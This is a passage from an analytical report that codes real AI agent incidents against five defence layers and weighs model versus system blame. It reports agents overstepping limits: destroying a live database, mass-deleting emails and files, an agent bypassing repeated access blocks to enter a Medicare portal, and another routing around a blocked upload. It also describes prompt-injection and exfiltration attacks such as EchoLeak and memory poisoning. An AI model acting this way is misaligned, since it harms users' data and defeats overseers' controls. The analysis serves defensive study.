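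Starting with every layer working and removing one at a time can give a badly misleading answer. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) tested four written safeguards against using another person's login and measured harm for all 16 combinations. With the paper's main model, either of two safeguards was enough alone, so an experimenter who removed one safeguard at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Removing a safeguard led to new harm in only 1.6% of runs when the others still protected the agent, compared with 42% when the removal left it exposed.

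The lost redundancy became visible when So and colleagues changed the model. One set of instructions looked safe after three deletions, but a weaker model following the same instructions misused credentials in 57.5% of runs. However, all four safeguards are lines in a prompt, so the experiment stays within one of the five layers, the model layer.

Other projects supply parts of the design. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a simulated control room for testing attacks on AI operators, has ten guardrails that experimenters can turn on or off independently. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) sets out a plan for disabling permission filtering, validation and confirmation one at a time, but its main evidence is a comparison of the safety layers as a group. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tests policy rules, human approval and data tracking against the same attacker and uses the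 same measure of harm for each. This is the right way to compare defences, though it covers only prompt injection. There still seems to be no equivalent for incidents without an attacker.

The number of runs depends on how sure the experimenters want to be. If *n* runs produce no harm, the upper end of the usual 95% interval (the Wilson interval, which Wang and colleagues use) is about 3.84/(*n* + 3.84):

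| Runs without harm | Harm rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 56% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 73 | 5% |
| 380 | 1% |

If an agent does harm nearly every time without a control, 15 clean runs with the control are enough to show that it usually works. If the agent does harm in only one in five runs without the control, the control has to bring the rate below 10% to stop the harm more often than not, and showing that takes 35 clean runs. Showing that a control is dependable takes many more.

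At 73 runs for each of the 32 combinations, testing one model on one incident takes 2,336 runs. Testing five models on ten incidents takes 116,800, about 18 times as many as the main runs of ROGUE-AI. Wang and colleagues spent less than two cents per session on average to run the five models, so the whole experiment would cost roughly $2,000 at the same rate. Building realistic versions of each layer for each incident would probably be harder than running the experiment.

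Controls that act after the model has chosen an action can be tested with less effort. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record an agent's run and then replay it, taking the model's outputs from the record while new code handles the tool call. They tried this on six small incidents, including an oversized refund and a deleted production file. In all six, the test failed with the original tool and passed once they added a guard, such as a spending cap or a check before deletion. Because the model's choice is fixed, a single replay can show whether the guard would have stopped that exact action. Wang and colleagues describe a similar project, Squidbrake, which reruns the commands from 12 reported incidents against its own rules.

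Chawla and Koul simulated the model's outputs and wrote the incidents, guards and tests together, so the six successes show that the mechanism works but reveal little about how often it would help. Replay also needs a recording of the run, which public reports rarely include, and it cannot show what a live agent would try after the guard refuses. When Claude Code could not upload a report to an internal drive, it turned to a public site. An experiment that ends at the first blocked action may therefore overstate how well a control works.

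## Incidents in which an attacker plants instructions

Prompt injection is especially hard to attribute, because the model takes the harmful step itself but on an outsider's instructions. Researchers have demonstrated many such attacks, but only 2 of the 72 real-world incidents of harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued were prompt injections.

### The case against the model and the case against the system

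The argument for blaming the model goes roughly like this:

1. The user sets the task. An email or web page that the agent reads along the way is material for the task and has no authority over it.
2. A competent human assistant sees the difference. Someone who has to summarise a letter does not post the company's files to the sender because the letter asks for them.
3. The prompt usually marks which text came from the user and which came from a tool, so the model has the information it needs.
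4. Different models comply with the same hostile text at very different rates, so compliance is avoidable.
5. A model that complies has therefore failed at something a model can do.

The argument for blaming the system starts from the model's limits:

1. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and no model separates them with certainty.
2. An attacker can try many times, against many targets, and needs only one success.
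3. Designers know this before they deploy an agent.
4. An injection can leak data only if the agent has private data, reads untrusted content and can send something out. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta".
5. Designers can remove or restrict at least one of the three.
6. If data leaks anyway, the designers failed to limit the agent's authority in advance.

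The weakest part of the case for blaming the model is the assumption that data and instructions are separate. Users often ask an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the setup steps in a project's documentation. The agent can't tell from a label showing the text's source whether the user wants it to act on that text.

In a small experiment reported in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz and asked for complete worked answers. One version contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. Spotting hidden text and deciding that it has no authority are evidently separate abilities. But the request was harmless, and a user who wants complete answers might well want that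 one too, so the result is weak evidence of how either assistant would treat a hidden request for confidential files.

The case for blaming the system relies heavily on demanding certainty from the model, which nobody demands of the other layers. Classifiers and human approvers also miss attacks, and an analyst can still say that they failed. Removing one of the three ingredients can also make an agent much less useful. An email assistant loses much of its purpose if it cannot read messages from strangers, see the user's mailbox or send replies. The Frontier Model Forum's brief suggests partial restrictions, such as sending only to approved recipients, and acknowledges that these also make the agent less useful.

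The two arguments conflict only if an incident must have a single cause. The model can fail and a later control can still be the last chance to stop the harm, as seems to have happened in EchoLeak.

### EchoLeak

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June.

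The attack began with an email from an outsider, worded like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, and the model followed the email's instructions. The model's answer included private data, formatted so that the data left the organisation when the interface automatically loaded outside content, without the employee having to click anything.

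Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first prompt injection weaponised to steal data from a production system, but the theft took place in a researchers' test, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both scores rate what an attacker could have done, so they aren't evidence that an attack occurred.

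The layers can be coded as follows:

| Layer | Status | Best product then available | Any conceivable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absent | Unknown | Yes |
| Classifier | Circumvented | Unknown | Yes |
| Permission system | Absent | Unknown | Yes |
| Sandbox | Not applicable | No | No |
| Egress control | Circumvented | Yes | Yes |

The classifier entry covers both the filter on incoming text, which missed the email, and the filter on outgoing answers, which missed the leak. The permission system is recorded as "absent" because no rule stopped Copilot from combining a stranger's email with internal files. Another coder might record it as "held", since Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. After the disclosure, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Such a rule would still let Copilot answer a question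 about an internal project, but would prevent it from summarising the day's mail.

Egress control, which restricts outbound requests, was the last layer that could have stopped the attack. The interface could load content only from approved destinations, but these included a Microsoft service that could forward the request. Copilot could have answered the employee's question without loading anything from outside, and email programs have long been able to block remote images until the reader asks for them. The first layer that could have stopped the attack is unknown, because no public test shows whether a better model or filter available in January 2025 would have stopped it more often than not.

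Microsoft's fix required no action from customers, which suggests that Microsoft held all the important controls. The same was true of ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes. An email with hidden instructions made the agent find sensitive data in a connected inbox and send it out, and the attack succeeded every time the researchers tested it. The outgoing request came from the service, so a customer's monitoring might not have recorded it. Containment is often the deployer's job, but for a hosted assistant it may be mostly the vendor's.

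### Instructions that wait in memory

Some agents keep notes between sessions, and planted text can get into those notes. According to Chu, a hostile document retrieved during a routine search can change an agent's behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Chu cites an attack that used only ordinary queries and inserted entries into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time.

An agent may save an attacker's text to its notes and act on it in a later session. By then the text looks like the agent's own record and its original source may be gone, so the model has much less reason to distrust it than when it first read the text in a document. An analyst who codes only the last harmful act could blame the model for a decision that was reasonable given its notes. Saving the text therefore needs its own entry, with its own layers. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that persist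 across sessions, so it is hard to say how often current models would save such text.

### Poisoned tools and skills

Agents also use components that other people write, including tools, which carry out actions, and skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular kind of work. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and feed hostile text to the model.

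In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the user installs a malicious mail tool. The agent uses it to send the messages the user wants, and the tool exposes the user's correspondence by copying every message to somebody else.

The model layer is "not applicable" here because the model sent an email at the user's request, through a tool the user had installed, and nothing available to it revealed the copying. A classifier that reviews the agent's actions would receive the same ordinary request. A scanner that reads the tool's code might find the extra recipient, but it is unknown whether any user had one.

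The permission system is "circumvented", because the user had to approve the tool and did. The company could have limited its agents to a directory of vetted tools, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as an existing practice. If the publisher can change a tool after it is vetted, the software also has to recheck the tool's contents. Adding that check ended the harm in one of the rebuilt incidents. A sandbox would not help, because the tool must reach the mail service to work.

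The egress entry depends on the agent's job. If the agent writes only to colleagues, a mail gateway can accept only known recipients, which would stop the copies. Egress control is then the last-opportunity layer. An agent that writes to new customers every day can't work under that rule, so its last-opportunity layer is the permission system.

How an incident is coded depends on what the poisoned component contains. If a skill contains a script that collects passwords saved on the computer, a sandbox could block the script's access to them. If the skill contains only written instructions to collect them, the model can refuse, and the incident is much closer to an ordinary prompt injection. A catalogue that labels all of these incidents "malicious component" doesn't show whether the model could have refused.

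### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, summarises the company's own report on the sequence of events:

| Date | What the attackers did | Known role of AI |
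|---|---|---|
| June | Infected a wallet developer's computer through a tampered software tool | None |
| September | Infected a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview | None |
| 20 October | Used that computer to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers | Used an internal Binance AI tool |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials and a malicious script to move the funds | None |

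The developer infected in June was trying to install an AI coding tool, but the infection came from a tampered copy of Homebrew, a conventional program for installing software, and didn't require a model to make a bad decision. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. Headlines gave AI a larger role than this. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the theft to "vibe coding", or writing software by describing it to an AI.

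Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. In the article's more detailed account, the tool only helped them reach two developers' systems, and nine days later they ran a script against the service that authorises wallet transactions.

Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, makes a similar point in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal lists a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says "none of it required a model". Segal regards the victim's own AI tool as the only new element.

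These accounts don't explain what the tool did on 20 October. It may have held credentials for the developers' machines, in which case the permission system is the most likely point of failure. It may have passed something malicious to colleagues who trusted its output, in which case the model or a classifier could have stopped it. Or the attackers may have planted no instructions and used the tool while posing as the engineer whose computer they controlled. The request would then have appeared to come from a legitimate employee, much as it did to Claude in Anthropic's credential-theft exercise. An analyst should code all five layers "unknown" for this step and should not count the theft as a prompt injection.

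The five layers don't apply to the final step, since no agent is known to have taken part in it. The last control was the wallet-signing service, which accepted the attackers' instructions. Monitoring and response also mattered. The first transfers took four minutes, but the attackers were still moving funds nearly four hours after they began. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and Binance had to devise new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations. About $2.85 billion, 45% of the total, was eventually frozen or intercepted.

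Binance's repairs also suggest that the fault lay outside the model. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. Segal advises running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a form of sandboxing that would have contained the fake coding test.

The AI tool may have been necessary to the theft, or attackers who already controlled an engineer's computer might have found another way to reach the wallet developers. How the theft is classified matters to anyone who weights incidents by money lost, because one $6.3 billion theft could outweigh everything else in a catalogue.

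### Training the model to resist

Developers distinguish planted instructions from direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the agent's rules. Direct attacks now rarely work in developers' tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of about 0.05% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives 0.01% for its successor. Planted instructions succeed more often. The table adds figures for Anthropic's models from VentureBeat, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which summarizes tests by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

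| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's tests, August 2026 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's tests, October 2026 | 2.87% | Cross |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
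| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, same coding test | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Gray Swan's tests, one attempt | About 18% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview, same tests, one attempt | 0.1% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |

Newer models generally resist planted instructions better. In the browser test without safeguards, the rate fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 5.9% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark.

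Comparisons between rows of the table are much less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests but 19.03% in the July test that Anthropic commissioned. Claude Opus 4.8 failed fifteen times as often in the browser as in the coding test. The tests differ in the attacks they use, the agent's surroundings, and the effort put into each attack. VentureBeat notes that the tests in OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. A model can do well on such tests and still be vulnerable to new attacks.

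Some of the lowest figures reflect safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. With Opus 4.8, these safeguards blocked about 98% of the browser attacks that succeeded without them, so using the 0.5% figure as a measure of the model's own robustness would overstate it.

A low attack success rate may still not be low enough, although TechRepublic stresses that these percentages are not the chance that a company will suffer a breach. If each attempt independently succeeded 2.87% of the time, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Someone who sent one hostile email to each of 1,000 comparable agents would expect about 29 to comply, or one if the rate were 0.1%. Real attempts are not independent, because some attacks work repeatedly and others never do, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide.

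### Filters and labels

Another approach changes the text the model receives, rather than the model itself. A filter tries to detect and remove hostile instructions. Labels mark outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request, and some systems transform the text to make its origin more obvious. These defences are attractive because a deployer can add them to an existing agent.

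Published results for defences against planted instructions often came from fixed collections of attacks. A real attacker can study the defence, see what it misses and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) attacked 12 defences this way and broke them. A good score on a fixed collection therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who knows about the defence. In EchoLeak, an attack on a commercial product, the email was written to get past a classifier built to catch injections.

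Testing has improved since then, mostly at the large developers. OpenAI used self-play to train a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models, and the 0.05% success rate for direct attacks comes from GPT-Red's attempts. The coding figures in Anthropic's June system card come from adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario. Academic work seems to have changed less. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and still lists limited adaptive testing of defences among the field's main weaknesses. It looks closely at only 22 attack studies, all with public materials, and cautions that its findings may not hold for the whole literature.

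The rebuilt incidents support the same caution, because instructions and labels let through far more harm once Wang and colleagues adapted the situation to them. Filters and labels can still be useful for stopping most careless attacks, and the browser results suggest that safeguards can help a great deal. But a deployer who gives an agent more access because it has a filter may end up less safe than before.

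### Separating control from data

CaMeL, a design that the Frontier Model Forum's brief describes, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted, Python-like language. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. The design does not depend on recognising an attack.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the delivery date in a supplier's email and put it in the calendar. CaMeL first writes a program, based only on the user's request, that fetches the email, extracts a date, and creates a calendar entry. A model then reads the email, but it can only return a value to the program and cannot add a step. If the email also contains a request for copies of the user's contracts, the program has no step that fetches them. Before each action, the interpreter checks the data against security policies, such as a rule against sending text from a confidential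 file to an outside address.

CaMeL gives a firmer guarantee than a filter because its interpreter enforces the rules however persuasive the text is. The guarantee covers actions and the flow of data, but it doesn't ensure that the data is true, so a dishonest supplier can still give a false date or, in a payment task, the wrong bank account. It also covers only actions that pass through the interpreter. In EchoLeak, the data left when the interface displayed an answer, so CaMeL would have helped only if its designers had treated displaying outside content as an action to check.

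An agent that must turn a request into a fixed program before reading any messages can no longer finish some tasks, such as "Do whatever the customer asks in this message." Somebody also has to write the policies that prevent leaks, and a policy strict enough to stop every leak will sometimes block legitimate work.

How many tasks an agent fails because of this defence probably varies a lot with the job. The rebuilt incidents showed no sign of a large drop in task completion for GPT-5.6-luna with data-flow tracking, the family of defences that includes CaMeL, but the runs with and without it covered different incidents. A fair estimate would need the same ordinary tasks run with and without the defence, including tasks in which the agent has to change its plan because of what it reads.

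Simpler designs remove part of the dangerous combination. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a "logged out" mode, in which an agent browses without the user's credentials and so has less private data to leak. It also describes link checks that stop an agent from automatically opening addresses that are not already publicly indexed. These checks are meant to prevent leaks in which the address itself carries the stolen data.

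### When "model failure" is informative

In every successful prompt injection, the model complied with the attacker's instructions. An analyst can therefore correctly code the model layer as "absent" in each of these incidents, but the total adds no information because it always equals the number of injections that worked.

Attributing an incident to the model is informative when a different model would have changed the outcome. To test this, an investigator can keep the system and the planted text the same and substitute the best model available at the time. If the attack then fails more often than not, the choice of model mattered, and the developer or deployer could have done something about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never caused harm in the rebuilt incidents with untrusted instructions, so it is informative to attribute the harm DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused in those incidents to the model.

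The Claude Cowork leak, in which documents left through Anthropic's own approved service, is a contrasting case. VentureBeat reports that the security firm PromptArmor got the attack to work against Claude Haiku and then against Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. A user could not have prevented the leak by choosing a better Claude model, although a competitor's model might have resisted the attack. Calling the leak a model failure adds little, whereas knowing that the filter could not distinguish one customer's account from another's shows directly what to repair.

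Blaming the user instead would be no more helpful. Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", reviewed Cowork and thought it unfair to expect non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions.

The answer can also change over time. Publicised exploits rarely caused harm with the recent models Wang and colleagues tested, so some attacks that worked against every model in 2025 may now count as avoidable. An incident record should therefore include whether anyone tried the same attack on another model available at the time. Without that comparison, the model entry should read "absent" for what happened and "unknown" for whether a better model would have helped.

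## Incidents with no attacker

An agent should refuse instructions in a planted email to send out confidential files. "Refusal" poorly describes what it should do when there is no attacker and someone has asked it to fix a bug, tidy a folder or clear out duplicate servers. Nobody would want it to decline these tasks, but it needs to notice that one step is dangerous, and then find another way or ask.

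### Recognising a hazard

Wang and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 164 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm. In 64 of them, a tool output had shown the hazard before the harmful step. In the other 100, the agent could have found it only by looking further. The agent never named the hazard in its text before the harmful step, although in 15 sessions it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. The sample excludes sessions in which an agent noticed the hazard and stopped, and a model may notice a hazard without writing it down. Even so, it seems that when an agent causes harm, it usually has not recognized the hazard.

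Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't directly address these incidents, because the request is harmless. A filter for malicious text won't catch them either, because the hazard is something like a file path or a long inbox. A classifier that reviews the agent's actions is more useful, because it can flag a mass deletion regardless of who asked for it. But as a precaution against attackers, Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it lacks some of the information that would reveal an ordinary hazard, such as a file listing that shows every document is empty.

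Safety tests have a similar gap. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry, which has 92 safety failures with no attacker, with InjecAgent, whose 1,054 test cases all involve an attacker because it is a prompt-injection benchmark. However, Wang and colleagues cite a review that found that most of 40 agent safety benchmarks test risks from outside the agent.

### What each cause points to

Four of the root causes in the ROGUE-AI catalogue give an analyst some idea of which layer to examine:

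| Root cause | What was missing | Layer it usually points to |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Something to separate the right database, file, recipient or amount from the wrong one | Permission system or sandbox if the task never needs the wrong target, otherwise the model |
| Unchecked authority | A confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope | Permission system |
| Goal overreach | A boundary around the task that the agent could not cross | Sandbox or egress control, or the model if no rule can express the boundary |
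| Instruction disregard | Anything that enforced the instruction | Model, and the permission system if a rule can express the instruction |

"Wrong target" is the least informative label for attributing an incident. If an agent deletes the live database instead of a test copy, separate credentials could have prevented this. But if an agent needs to be able to pay two approved suppliers and pays the wrong one, only the model or a person could have caught the mistake.

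Incidents of "unchecked authority" are, almost by definition, attributable to the permission system. Wang and colleagues give the example of coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public code repositories under employees' accounts.

When an agent disregards an explicit instruction, the failure is primarily the model's, but containment can help if the instruction can be written as a rule that the system enforces. For example, read-only credentials can easily enforce "don't change the database", but "don't upset the customer" is hard to turn into an access restriction.

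In cases of goal overreach, an agent may cross a limit that only someone other than its user can enforce. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cyber security agency, describes an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either step but could not restrict what the gym's system would accept, so only the gym could have stopped one customer's agent from changing another customer's place.

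### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On 26 February 2026 Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record, called the state file, of what it manages. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives this sequence:

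1. Claude advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform. Grigorev combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5–10 a month.
2. The state file was still on an old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build a second copy. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources and stopped the run.
3. Grigorev asked Claude to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile fetched an archive from the old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets.
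4. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. Claude wrote that deleting through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" and ran a command that destroys everything in the state file. This sounded logical to Grigorev, who let it run.

The command destroyed the live database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It also deleted the automatic snapshots.

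Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but does not by itself explain the deletion. The command deleted the course platform because an old state file had replaced the newer one during the clean-up. With the newer file in place, the same command would have removed only the duplicates.

The model layer's status is "absent" because Claude announced the command but did not ask for approval. Claude's earlier advice to keep the two sites apart was good, and following it would probably have prevented the loss. But that advice concerned an earlier decision, so it belongs in the field for what started the harm.

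The permission system counts as "misconfigured". The agent's credentials allowed it to delete the live database, the command ran with automatic approval, and AWS's deletion protection was off. Unlike Replit's customer, Grigorev could have changed all of these settings, so the permission system was the last-opportunity layer even if the only change the analyst may imagine is correcting the settings.

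Deletion protection might not have been enough, because anyone with sufficient access can turn it off, and this agent had just switched methods when its first one failed. A separate AWS account for the course platform, with credentials the agent did not hold, would have been more reliable, and the agent could still have deleted the duplicates. A sandbox on Grigorev's computer would have helped little, since the job required access to AWS.

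Grigorev accepts the blame and regrets delegating the Terraform commands. It was not a beginner's mistake. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, notes that Terraform is part of the DataTalks.Club curriculum.

### Emails, tokens and placeholder files

Wang and colleagues describe three other cases only briefly, so more of the entries have to stay "unknown".

The first incident involved OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. Its user, whom a Windows Central headline identifies as Meta's safety director, had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. When a conversation grows too long for the model, an agent's software can compact it by replacing earlier parts with a shorter version. OpenClaw's compaction dropped the user's instruction, and the agent then deleted more than 200 emails.

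The model could not obey an instruction that was no longer in its prompt, so this was not instruction disregard, although it looks like it. The model's status is still "absent", because a careful assistant would ask before deleting 200 emails, whatever its instructions. But a perfectly obedient model could have done the same. Permissions that let the agent read the mailbox but not delete from it would have enforced the instruction even after it was gone from the prompt. The permission system was therefore the last-opportunity layer.

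In the cryptocurrency case, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $441,000 as a tip to someone who had posted a sad story on X. CoinDesk's headline put the value at $250,000, so the figure is uncertain. Wang and colleagues identify the hazard as a token amount in the wrong unit. The error in the amount, rather than the story, made the loss so large, although one could argue that the recipient was an attacker if the story was false.

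The agent needed permission to send tokens, so the feasible control was a spending cap. The software would have to cap the dollar value, because a cap on the number of tokens could repeat the unit mistake. A better model might also have been enough to prevent the transfer. When Wang and colleagues recreated it, the older Llama-3.1-8B repeated the transfer, but GPT-5.6-luna did not in 60 sessions.

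In the third case, Claude Cowork deleted files. Apple's iCloud can save disk space by keeping a file online and leaving only a placeholder on the computer. According to a user's bug report that Wang and colleagues cite, Cowork copied empty placeholders of this kind while reorganising documents, then deleted the originals. They also cite a separate complaint from a user who asked Cowork to organise a desktop and lost a folder of family photographs.

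The placeholder deletion is the purest failure of recognition among these cases. In the rebuilt version, Codex and Claude Code both repeated it in all three of their sessions, and the matched controls lost no files. The copies could pass the user's own check, because a copy of a placeholder matches the placeholder. Asking the user for confirmation might not have helped, since the user would also have believed the copies were complete.

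Cowork could not have done the work without permission to move files and clear away the originals. A rule in the permission system that let it move files to the trash but never delete them permanently would probably have saved the documents. The model layer has also improved, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer made this mistake.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of correspondence tabled in parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The incident became public in September.

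OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had used a vulnerability in the public reporting interface without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks.

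This was goal overreach, and "refusal" fits this case better than it fits the others. The research request was legitimate, but a series of blocks is a plain sign that someone does not want a visitor to go further, so the model should have declined to take the next step.

Its status is therefore "absent". Information Age describes it as an internal agent without the safeguards typical of public models. Those safeguards might have been refusal training, classifiers or both, so the classifier entry stays "unknown".

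Containment is harder to judge. The agent needed the web for its research, and a list of approved sites would probably have included a portal that publishes health spending statistics. A tool that served only stored copies of web pages would have kept the agent away from the live server, but it would also have blocked ordinary queries to the portal. OpenAI has not published enough detail to show whether that would have ruined the research. Fixing the portal's own vulnerability, which was there for human visitors too, might also have prevented the incident.

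Wang and colleagues recreated a version of this incident. Five models entered a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. Their agents used a sign-in saved in the browser, but OpenAI says its agent used no account. The experiment shows that current models readily use access they happen to have, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would exploit a vulnerability.

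Slow detection delayed Services Australia's repair of the portal. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and OpenAI's use of a general government mailbox.

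Coded by the best product then available, the five cases look like this:

| Case | Model | Classifier | Permission system | Sandbox | Egress control | Last-opportunity layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Absent | Unknown | Misconfigured | Unknown | Not applicable | Permission system |
| OpenClaw emails | Absent | Unknown | Absent or misconfigured | Not applicable | Not applicable | Permission system |
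| Wallet transfer | Absent | Unknown | Absent or misconfigured | Not applicable | Not applicable | Permission system |
| Cowork placeholders | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Not applicable | Not applicable | Permission system |
| Medicare portal | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The permission system appears four times partly because the last-opportunity rule favours later layers. Those four entries also cover very different controls, from a separate cloud account to a trash folder.

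### Kiro and the AWS outage

Press reports attributed a 2025 AWS outage to Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, which they said had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls". PC Gamer's headline included both explanations. Amazon titled its reply *AI coding bot didn't take down AWS, Amazon confirms*.

Both explanations can be true. Suppose Kiro chose to delete the environment and the access controls allowed it. The outage would not have happened if Kiro had chosen a less destructive repair or had lacked the access. The choice and the access are then each a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley split gives each a half. An analyst would record the model as "absent" and the permission system as "misconfigured", and would name the permission system as the last-opportunity layer.

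Amazon's title could also mean that the outage was too limited to count as taking down AWS. That would be a claim about the size of the harm, and it could be true whatever the cause was.

The two explanations assign responsibility differently. If Kiro's decision was the problem, its developer has to improve the product, and every customer who uses it has some reason to worry. If the access controls were the problem, whoever set them has to fix them, and customers can protect themselves by setting their own correctly. Amazon makes Kiro and runs AWS, so it is responsible either way, but it has an incentive to blame the access controls because that does less damage to the reputation of a product it sells. Journalists have the opposite incentive, since a rogue AI makes a better story than a permissions mistake.

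As in the Replit incident, what people blame also depends on what they consider normal. Most readers will find the deletion strange, but a cloud engineer may be more surprised that the agent had the access to do it.

Calling the permission system "misconfigured" assumes that a correct setting would have stopped the deletion and still let Kiro work. If Kiro's task was to repair the environment, it may have needed to delete parts of it, and the missing control would then be a confirmation step. If Kiro asked and an engineer approved the deletion, the permission system's status would be "overruled", which puts more of the responsibility on the engineer. The original request, the access settings and any approval prompts would resolve most of this uncertainty.

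Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident with other models. GPT-5.6-luna did not delete the environment in any of 30 repeated sessions, and no model reproduced the incident in a second version set in cloud operations. In these rebuilds, deletion was evidently not the obvious choice, which slightly supports the press account. But the rebuilds may have lacked whatever led Kiro to delete the environment.

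### The Swedish television deletion

Tom's Hardware blamed an AI agent in its headline for deleting a Swedish television broadcaster's files, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. If a person deleted the files, none of the five layers applies and the event doesn't belong in a catalogue of agent incidents.

"Human error" could also describe an employee who gave an agent too much access, which would make the event similar to Amazon's version of the Kiro outage. Before dropping such a record, an analyst should find out who or what issued the command. Here it seems reasonable to believe the broadcaster, which has less reason to protect an agent's reputation than a company that sells one.

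Tom's Hardware also reported that a backup had failed, so the production team had to edit the show again. A working backup would have saved the season no matter who deleted it.

### Would least privilege have prevented these?

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975, and Wang and colleagues recommend it because it limits the cost of an agent's mistakes. One might go further and claim that it would have prevented most of these incidents. The cases give that claim only partial support:

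| Case | Did the task need the access that did the damage? | Would least privilege have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
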